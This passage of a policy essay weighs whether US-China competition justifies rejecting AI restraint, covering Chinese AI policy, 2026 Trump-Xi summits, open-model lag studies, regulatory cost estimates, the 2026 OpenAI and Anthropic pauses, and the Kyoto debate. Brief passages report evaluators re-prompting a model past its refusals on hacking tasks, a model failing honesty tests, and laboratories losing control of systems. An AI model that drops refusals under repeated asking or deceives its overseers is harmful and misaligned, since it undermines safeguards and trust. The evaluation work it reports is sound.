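Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", in a passage that Alberto quotes. It accused Washington of trying to preserve its dominance in advanced technology and exclude China from the global governance of AI, which would make "slowing down" a euphemism for containment.

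There is a good deal of truth in it. The chip controls exist to keep China behind, and a country that agrees to a shared limit on the pace of AI development while it is behind will probably stay there. The New Indian Express points out that the same measures would also hold back other countries, including India. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed that American companies were close to AGI. So the controls that give the United States time to slow down may also make China less willing to slow down with it.

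Amodei's language may do further damage. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate after being called a "grave danger". He accepts that export controls may be sound but would put more emphasis on what both countries stand to lose. Rendall and colleagues go further. They see no clear public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and they would start with joint safety research to avoid provoking a race.

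Amodei's supporters can reply that rivals do make such deals. The United States signed its first missile agreements with the Soviet Union in 1972 while restricting exports of advanced technology to it. But by then the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles, and China may also prefer to catch up before it accepts limits. Washington could try to change that by offering chips in return for inspections, although Amodei wants to keep the export controls during talks.

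A hostile newspaper article is also poor evidence of what a government would accept in private. Before the September talks between the two governments, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged them to discuss how to moderate the speed of AI development. It admitted that this might seem "a fool's errand" but thought that not trying would be more foolish. If China refuses, American companies could still let evaluators in and agree on common standards.

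### Where the four positions differ

The table shows how the main positions on the China argument treat its four premises.

| Position | 1. The rival will build advanced AI whatever we do | 2. Our restraint will not prevent it | 3. Restraint would cost us the lead | 4. It is worse if the rival leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Advanced AI is inevitable** | Accept: somebody will build it | Accept | Accept for a country that refuses AI | Do not need it |
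| **Restraint hands China the lead** | Accept | Accept | Accept, though some make an exception for mild rules | Accept |
| **The race is largely a story** | Doubt it: Chinese policy is not aimed at AGI | Reply that most rules have other purposes | Reject for most rules | Divided |
| **Restraint on conditions** | Divided: some accept it unless a deal binds China, others see no sign that China is racing | Accept for permanent prevention, but think delay worth having | Accept only if the slowdown uses up the lead | Mostly accept, but many think losing control would be worse |

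Evidence can do most to settle premises 1 and 3. Premise 4 is harder to settle this way, because people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about how much danger from AI they would accept to keep China from leading.

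## Would China press ahead regardless?

Premise 1 is that China will build advanced AI whatever the United States does. China does want to lead the world in AI, as people who defend the premise usually point out, but a government can want to lead an industry without trying to build superintelligence, and one that is trying may be doing so only because its rival is. Defending the premise therefore requires evidence about what China wants, what it is building, and what it would do if the United States held back.

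### A plan to lead

In 2017 China's leaders published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In January 2025 state investors set up a fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) for AI companies. Two months later officials announced another fund, which they expected to attract about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years for AI, quantum technology, hydrogen energy and other fields.

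The larger fund averages about $7 billion a year, shared among several technologies. Amazon alone planned to spend about $100 billion in 2025, mostly on data centres for AI. The two funds are only part of Chinese spending, since local governments subsidise computing power and Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan of its own over three years. Even so, the two funds look more like the industrial policy China used for solar panels and electric cars than like a Manhattan Project.

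The government's main AI policy, the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, also emphasises widespread use. It covers industry, science, public services and daily life, and aims for AI devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. A country could meet most of those targets with models months behind the best, so a government that mainly cares about meeting them has less reason to overtake the leaders.

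China could still pursue AGI alongside wide use of AI, as American companies do. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or just general-purpose AI.

### The laboratories and the state

Some Chinese companies say they want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, called AGI his company's goal in interviews in 2023 and 2024. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had made AGI the company's primary objective, and counts Alibaba among the established firms now aiming for superintelligence. These companies are capable enough to take seriously, since the best Chinese models are only months behind American ones.

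The Chinese government may not share a company's goal, though. It has shut down profitable industries when it disliked their effects. In July 2021 it banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects, which destroyed most of a business worth roughly $100 billion. The ban shows that the party can overrule investors, but tutoring had no military value, and the party might never treat AI the same way.

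Experts disagree about what the Chinese government is aiming for. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is racing to superintelligence, partly because they do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download some of their strongest models, which would be odd if the goal were a decisive military advantage. But there are some signs of greater caution. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

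*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a 2024 passage in which even Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to race, wrote about what would happen "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] mobilizes in the race to AGI". He was warning that China could become a formidable competitor, not reporting that its government had already mobilised. The party could have done so since, but a hawk who says it has needs newer evidence than his essay.

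### Chips that China did not buy

Critics of the race framing often mention China's shortage of computing power, which affects how fast China can develop AI but is poor evidence of how fast it wants to. Liang said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced American AI chip that Chinese companies may buy under licence. In November 2026 Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders" for it because China was trying to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought the Chinese chips were probably many years behind.

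If the Chinese government believed that the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the world, and that this might happen within two or three years, it should have wanted every H200 it could get. The small number of orders suggests that it has a longer timetable and cares more about not depending on American suppliers. But a government preparing for a long race might also accept a slower start to secure its own supply. Bessent's account may also be biased, because he was defending his administration's export policy when he gave it.

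### Rules for chatbots, and what they miss

China has had binding national rules on chatbots since August 2023, despite Trump's claim that it has no guardrails. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must use lawfully obtained training data and prevent their systems from producing banned content, including calls to overthrow the government. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy.

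Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video. Rules on human-like AI services followed on 15 July 2026. They cover products that imitate a human personality and form an emotional relationship with the user, such as AI companions. The draft regulators published in December 2025 would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have an employee take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide.

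The rules have large gaps. The 2023 measures exempt AI that an organisation develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a laboratory's internal tests. An accident in China like the Hugging Face break-in would fall under the ordinary laws on hacking and network security, but the chatbot rules would not have prevented it. None of these rules limits how much computing power a company may use to train a model, or requires the company to prove before training that the model will stay under control. A Chinese standards committee listed loss of control among the risks of AI in a safety framework of September 2025, but the framework is voluntary. The chatbot rules were also not written to restrain the armed forces or the police.

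China has accepted both a labelling law and safety tests for chatbots, so an American who opposes either on the ground that China would never accept it is mistaken. But China's rules mostly control what AI tells the public, which the party has its own reasons to control. They are much weaker evidence that China would limit how capable AI becomes.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

Diplomacy offers more direct evidence of what China might agree to. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November.

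Ten days before the Washington talks, China's Foreign Ministry responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said AI should develop openly for everyone's benefit (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Hawks can reasonably treat this as a rejection of Amodei's plan, which would have kept China behind. But in the remarks Chen reports, Guo did not say China would refuse to slow down on equal terms.

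Two experts quoted in the same party newspaper article were more specific. Xin Qiang of Fudan University in Shanghai said that AI governance should not "lock in existing technological advantages". Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, said that the United States would not constrain China's progress. Ma's remark supports premise 1. Xin objected to the terms of a deal, and a government that shared that objection might accept a limit that left it room to catch up.

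Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Bessent had worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before Xi arrived. Xi said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. His foreign minister, Wang Yi, said both leaders wanted to make good use of the dialogue and prevent misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

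Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough to raise through the AI safety channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The day after the visit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. He first applied this to "any military decisions" and then, in the same interview, to "major" operations, a much narrower promise. No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

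The official accounts of the two summits differ in several places. The American wording for September comes from the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from the state news agency Xinhua, in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) for September and *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) for November.

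| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the dialogue (September)** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Its next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Incident channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| **Military AI (Shenzhen)** | People must take part in major decisions, according to Bessent | No mention |
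| **AI safety in general (Shenzhen)** | "Joint guardrails", according to Trump | More communication about safety risks, and AI always under human control |

Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The White House reported that both sides had agreed to use the term, but Xinhua kept using "AI". So its use does not mean that the two governments are negotiating about superintelligence in the usual sense.

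The difference over military AI is more serious. Xi's statement that AI must always remain under human control could cover weapons, but it doesn't commit the Chinese army to anything specific. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would also have to decide what counts as human involvement. It could mean that a commander approves a whole operation and lets a machine choose the targets, or that a commander has to confirm every strike.

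Both armies have a motive to interpret the promise loosely. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI so that it can make decisions faster than its opponents. Rendall and colleagues add that automation can appeal to a country that fears losing ground, and mention the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

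On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI because the technology "may be too super". He gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported that he said "Whoever wins SI wins" at the same press conference. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told the newspaper that Washington seemed to want to manage the risks with China while keeping its technological lead.

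Neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow AI development. They have agreed to talk, to warn each other of accidents and, by Bessent's account, to keep people involved in major military decisions. Bessent said that the military promise had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories still had to stay ahead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent.

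Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They are expected to discuss tariff cuts and a trade truce that runs out on 10 January 2027. The "joint guardrails" might come up too, but Trump has not said when negotiators will begin work on them.

### Two Chinas that look the same

It is still unclear what China would do if the United States held back, because the United States has not tried it. OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 came closest to a test, but they were short and involved only one company. The United States has also not publicly offered China a mutual slowdown.

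China's behaviour so far cannot settle the matter either. In both of the games described earlier, the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, a country does better to race if its rival is racing. China would therefore be racing now whether it intended to race regardless or would gladly hold back if America did too. We should expect to see Chinese data centres, state funds and fast-improving models in either case, so neither hawks nor their critics can use them to show whether China would reciprocate.

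China's friendly statements are also weak evidence that it would limit AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* suggests that Xi was warm to Trump in Shenzhen mainly because he wanted to stop further American chip controls. Even a Chinese government that did not intend to limit AI would have had the same reason to promise that the technology would stay under human control.

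An act that would set back a racing country is far better evidence that China would reciprocate than a statement it could easily make either way. Suppose we start by thinking it equally likely that China would reciprocate and that it would race regardless. If a reciprocating China would make the promise about human control 90 per cent of the time and a racing China 80 per cent, hearing the promise should raise our estimate that China would reciprocate only from 50 to 53 per cent. Now suppose a reciprocating China would let foreign inspectors count the chips in its largest data centres 30 per cent of the time, but a racing China only 3 per cent. If China let the inspectors in, our estimate should rise from 50 to 91 per cent. These numbers are invented, but similar numbers would give the same general result.

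Outsiders cannot see much of the information they would need to judge whether China would press ahead. The Politburo does not publish its debates, so outsiders cannot tell whether its members expect superintelligence in three years or in thirty, or how likely they think a disaster is. Companies do not have to announce their largest training runs. Secret military projects could also exist, and the history of Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret bioweapons program, shows that a lack of public evidence does not prove there are none.

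If Beijing believed it was in a race to superintelligence, it might move scarce chips from many companies to one or two laboratories, stop them from giving away their best models, and buy every American chip it could. None of these steps would be conclusive alone. A company might keep a model private because it was dangerous, for example, or because it wanted to charge for it. Several of these steps at once would be strong evidence for the hawks' view, although even then China might be responding to the American effort.

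If China were willing to reciprocate, it might extend its rules from public chatbots to the training and internal testing of its most powerful models, which would slow its own laboratories. In talks, it might propose a definition of a "major" military operation, or say what it wanted in return for a limit on AI development, such as access to better chips. A demand for chips would annoy hawks, but it would be some evidence of willingness to reciprocate, because a government that planned to race regardless would have less reason to bargain seriously, unless it meant to take the chips and cheat.

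The incident channel could provide an early and fairly easy test. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a system and Beijing reported it before anyone abroad had noticed, China would be admitting a weakness to its main rival to reduce a shared danger. The United States could make such a report more likely by using the channel first, since American companies have already had several accidents of this kind and made many of them public anyway.

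## What one country's restraint would cost and achieve

Even if China would race whatever other countries did, an American rule might still do enough good to outweigh its drawbacks. Premise 2 of the China argument is that American restraint would do no good because it would not prevent advanced AI, and premise 3 is that it would give up the entire American lead. Whether either premise is true depends on the rule.

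### Harms that stay at home

The futility argument does not apply to rules against harms that happen within one country, because that country's courts can deal with them. If a lender in Ohio uses an AI system that turns down black applicants more often than white applicants with the same finances, a law against this protects the applicants whether or not a company in Hangzhou is training a stronger model. The same is true of a law that makes a company liable when its chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt himself.

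Many of the laws that people oppose by citing competition with China have nothing to do with who builds the best model. For example, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a document opposing a ten-year ban on state AI laws, warned that the ban would block lawsuits over fraud, wrongful death, insurance denials and discrimination whenever an AI system was involved. That was an opponent's reading of a broadly worded bill, and a court might have read it more narrowly.

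Some of these harms do cross borders. A fraudster abroad can clone a grandson's voice with a Chinese model that no American rule covers. Even then, a state can require its own banks to hold suspicious transfers.

Rules against local harms still have drawbacks, so the jeopardy argument can apply to them. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that China's best chance of winning lies in applications, such as factories and drones, rather than in the models themselves. He therefore worries less about safety rules for the largest developers than about laws like Colorado's AI Act of 2024. By his account, schools, hospitals and employers that use AI to make decisions must, under the act, assess it for discrimination every year, tell the people affected and let them appeal. He thinks some would give up on AI rather than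 comply, but he doesn't estimate how many and says the effect is hard to measure.

Like emissions standards, such rules can also create demand for technology. Navigating AI Risks cites a 1974 law that limited how much cardholders had to pay for fraudulent credit card charges. The payment networks could no longer pass those losses on, so they developed neural networks to spot unusual spending, one of the technology's first commercial uses.

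In 2023, Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* argued that "Because China" was a reason for caution. It suggested that America was more likely to lose to China by falling into disorder from job losses and armies of bots, while China stayed stable, than by being invaded. That is speculation, but the article adds that the disorder would be bad for Americans whatever happened to China.

### How far behind are the followers?

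Other dangers are shared between countries. American models that refuse to help with hacking or making biological weapons protect people only until somebody releases an equally capable model that does not refuse.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimates how many months open models lag behind closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

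Developers cannot withdraw an open model or watch how people use it. When DeepSeek's V4 Pro refused some of the hacking tasks, AISI asked again until it complied. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.2's successor turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. So premise 2 is largely right about safeguards against misuse, since one country's safeguards will not permanently keep a capability from criminals. The safeguards delay criminals by some months, during which defenders can use the closed models to find and repair weaknesses.

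Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found a similar gap in general ability, using an index that combines results from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it measured how far back one had to go to find a time when the best model available was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The gap averaged four months. This method is generous to open models, because it counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in as few as 5 per cent of simulated reruns of the data. When Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

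Both results measure how far open models lag, which only approximates China's lag behind the United States. The leading open models are mostly Chinese, but Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed, and OpenAI and Google have released open ones. If the best Chinese model is closed, China is closer to the United States than the open models suggest. AISI tested only hacking and warns against applying its result to other abilities. Both institutes count from release dates, so their results leave out models that companies have built but not released.

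Direct comparisons of the two countries tend to give longer gaps. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, and estimated that it was about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). The tests DeepSeek chose to report suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, and some used questions that were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for them. DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. In a comparison by country, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

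The gap between US and Chinese models can look small when it is measured in test scores instead of months. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives Stanford University's figure of 2.7 per cent. But the gap in scores depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a set of hard science questions and 33 points behind on a set of reasoning puzzles.

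Measuring the American lead in months is also imprecise. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, companies release models in jumps, so the estimate depends partly on whether one compares the follower with the leader's model just above it or just below it. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The American lead is therefore probably closer to seven or eight months than to four.

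### A four-month lead, spent at different speeds

A four-month lead is still a useful example, because restraint is hardest to defend when the lead is short. Suppose both countries normally progress at the same pace. If a rule slows American developers by 10 per cent, they make 10.8 months of normal progress in a year while Chinese developers make 12, so the lead shrinks by 1.2 months. The last column shows the results if half of China's progress depends on America's, so that a 10 per cent slowdown in the United States also slows China by 5 per cent.

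| American slowdown | Lead lost in a year, China unaffected | China draws level, if unaffected | China draws level, if half dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 per cent** | 0.12 months | After about 33 years | After about 67 years |
| **10 per cent** | 1.2 months | After 3 years 4 months | After 6 years 8 months |
| **30 per cent** | 3.6 months | After about 13 months | After about 27 months |
| **Complete stop** | The whole lead | After 4 months | After 8 months |

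Premise 3 is therefore a fair description of both a long halt and a rule that slows developers by 30 per cent, which would use up the lead in little more than a year. It's a poor description of a 1 per cent rule, which would take 33 years to use up the lead, because nobody can say what AI will look like by then. With a seven-month lead, every time in the table would be 75 per cent longer.

The example assumes that nothing else changes the lead, but China might spend more if it saw a chance to overtake, or new chip controls might slow it down. A rule that only delays releases, such as a month of tests on each finished model, would set a company back by a month in total, not a month every year.

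The most important omission may be AI's contribution to its own development. If the leader's models speed up its research, losing a month now could set it back by more than a month later, and the steady pace assumed in the table would be wrong. On the other hand, catching up is easier than overtaking, because a Chinese company that had relied on American work would have no more advanced work to follow once it caught up.

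### What would the rules cost?

Placing a real rule in the table requires knowing how much it would slow developers, which few people on either side have tried to estimate. Alexander made a rough attempt for two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. He says they mainly require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results.

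He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that already test models, had annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million, and from this he allowed $25 million for a company doing the same work. He expected a model like GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most 0.1 per cent. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1 per cent of training costs. He added another 1 per cent for the rules he expected campaigners to ask for next, which would require outside audits and technology that shows where chips are.

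Alexander put America's advantage in computing power at ten to one. If training costs 2 per cent more, the advantage falls to about 9.8 to one. He also estimated that a tenfold advantage was worth one to two years. If each doubling of computing power gains the same amount of time, the extra 2 per cent would set the United States back three to six days. Even if he was wrong by a factor of ten, the delay would be one to two months, and it would not grow over time.

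These figures come from guesses and conversations, and Astral Codex Ten is openly on the side of AI safety. The method also converts everything into money, which can understate the effect of delays. A regulator who took three months to read a safety report could hold up a company for that long while adding almost nothing to its training costs. Alexander's estimate is best for the kind of law he examined, which requires companies to disclose and test but does not make them wait for permission.

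His comparison with chip exports is stronger. He cites projections that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about twice as much if the US government let Nvidia sell China its advanced chips. Anyone who fears losing the lead should care far more about chip exports than about a 2 per cent cost. Some safety rules might also protect the lead, since SB 53 requires companies to report how they guard their models against theft.

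The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple, has published a much larger figure. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) claims that preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter, would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 and help America beat China.

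The first $39 billion would come from cheaper contractors. CCIA starts with a survey figure that AI makes workers 15 per cent more productive, assumes, without evidence, that preemption would increase the use of AI by a fifth, and calculates a 3 per cent saving on $1.3 trillion of professional services.

The other $561 billion would come from taxes on a larger economy. CCIA uses an estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise American output by 1.5 per cent by 2035. It then counts the tax on that whole increase as a benefit of preemption. This makes sense only if state laws would otherwise stop AI from adding anything to the economy. If state laws would reduce AI's contribution by a tenth, preempting them would add about $56 billion in tax revenue.

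Wagener, the CCIA economist who produced the estimate, has also put the savings from preemption at up to $269 billion, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the assumptions. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the $600 billion figure is not an independent estimate. Fifty different sets of rules could be a burden, especially for small companies. But CCIA doesn't estimate how many months they would take off the lead, which it would need to do to support its remark about China.

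Opponents of preemption can be just as vague. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, an essay on the New York State Senate's website, calls the cost of regulation "trivial for trillion dollar companies" and complains that supporters of preemption have not estimated it. The claim is plausible for Google, but we can't infer much from it about the cost to a start-up or a school.

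### The speedboat and the water skier

In 2023 Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in Foreign Affairs that Chinese developers of language models relied heavily on American research, and that regulation would not end the United States' lead. According to The Conversation, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has since compared the United States to a speedboat and China to the water skier it pulls, who slows down if the boat does.

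Chinese laboratories keep up with American ones partly through distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic, which would profit from tighter export controls, says they have stayed close by distilling American models on a large scale and exploiting gaps in the controls.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a more detached account of how companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay fairly close behind them. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. The followers could invent better methods, but most experiments also need computing power, and the leaders can pay more for talent. The followers could also copy the leaders' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins,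 within seven months of its release. But the leaders can copy the followers too, and they keep advancing while the followers train their copies.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, helps followers most. DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to train a smaller model, which scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8 per cent. Developers can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models process, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch's author guesses that distillation lets a follower manage with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. He calls the evidence patchy and notes that distilled models may do better on popular tests than in general use.

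A joint British and American test of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is consistent with this. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. On 41 flaws in Chrome's code, it never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which the best models achieved on about 20. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness, but the test did not examine how Moonshot trained the model.

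Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, but nobody has measured how much, so the figure of one half in the table is a guess. DeepSeek has invented methods that other companies use, and Chinese companies would still have their own engineers and chips if every American laboratory closed.

Followers' dependence on the leader's models also affects how much a rule would shrink the national lead. A follower can distil only a model that it can use. If a rule made an American company test a model for two months before release, Chinese developers would have to wait two months longer to train on its answers, while the company could keep working with it. The company might lose sales without the lead shrinking. A rule that slowed the research itself would shrink the lead more, because followers could keep learning from everything already on the market.

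### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, the two leading American companies stopped some of their work. OpenAI suspended training of its most advanced models for two weeks in August after detecting safety risks in its next model, Astra, according to *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026). At the end of that month, Anthropic wrote that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

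OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in late September. It also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed tests of safety and honesty (Stanciuc, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, 2026). By 17 November, less than eight weeks after the pause began, it had resumed training with the models' internet access cut off (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

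Chinese companies kept releasing models that summer. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's new GLM-5.3 could do much of the programming work on which Anthropic had built its revenue. But in October, Epoch AI judged GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. AISI had put GLM-5.3's predecessor four to seven months behind. These figures give no sign that the gap closed, though because the two institutes used different tests, they can't show that it grew.

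OpenAI does not seem to have fallen behind its American rivals either. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after news of the first pause, and said the model surpassed Anthropic's best, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, nearly two months after OpenAI scrapped its predecessor. That day Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a test of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. Those two were apparently GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, both from companies that had paused.

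This is good evidence against the idea that any interruption gives China the lead, but weak evidence of how far a longer one would set a company back. A two-week delay is far too short to detect when estimates of how far the same Chinese model lags range from two to eight months. OpenAI may also have done most of the work on its autumn models before it stopped, in which case the effect would appear in later ones. Neither company stopped everything, so their researchers could presumably use the time for other work, which they could not do under a general halt.

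## The same argument in climate policy

In the 1990s, long before anyone applied the argument to AI, American politicians argued that China would make it pointless for the United States to limit its carbon dioxide emissions. Nearly thirty years later, we can check which of their predictions came true, whether voters agreed, and how courts responded to the argument.

### Ninety-five votes to none

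In 1997 governments were negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that would set binding limits on rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. They had agreed in Berlin two years earlier that developing countries such as China would take on no new commitments in that round. On 25 July the U.S. Senate voted 95 to 0 for *S. Res. 98* (1997), a non-binding resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. It set two conditions for signing any such treaty. Developing countries had to accept "new specific scheduled commitments" in the same period as rich ones, and the treaty could not seriously harm the American economy.

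Senators made both the futility and the jeopardy arguments that day, as the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) shows. Hagel said global emissions would keep rising if 130 developing countries were exempt. Wendell Ford of Kentucky predicted that for every ton rich countries saved, developing countries would emit another ton "and then some". He also said the treaty would drive American jobs overseas, and gave an estimate of 600,000 a year.

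Byrd and Hagel supported the same resolution for different reasons. Hagel called the science "inconclusive and contradictory" and doubted the need for a treaty or any other restraint. Byrd believed that people were warming the planet, and he supported restraint on the condition that every large emitter start acting at once. He did not ask China for cuts as deep as America's, and said its first commitments could be modest.

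President Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001 President George W. Bush wrote that he opposed it because it "exempts 80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would damage the economy (White House, *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig*, 2001). He cited the 95–0 vote as evidence of consensus. In the same letter he refused to limit carbon dioxide from American power plants, but gave other reasons, such as electricity prices and gaps in the science.

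In a speech later that year, Bush said that the rest of the world emitted 80 per cent of greenhouse gases and that Kyoto "entirely exempted" China (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2001). That figure included emissions from Europe, Japan and Russia, which had all agreed to limits under Kyoto. The 80 per cent in his letter, by contrast, seems to have been a share of the world's population, and the exempt countries produced a much smaller share of the world's emissions.

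The Senate's conditions remained in use after the debate over Kyoto. The Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* applied them to the next big round of talks, in 2009. Donald Trump later complained that the Paris Agreement of 2015 was mainly about other countries "gaining a financial advantage over the United States".

### Too small, too trusting or too late

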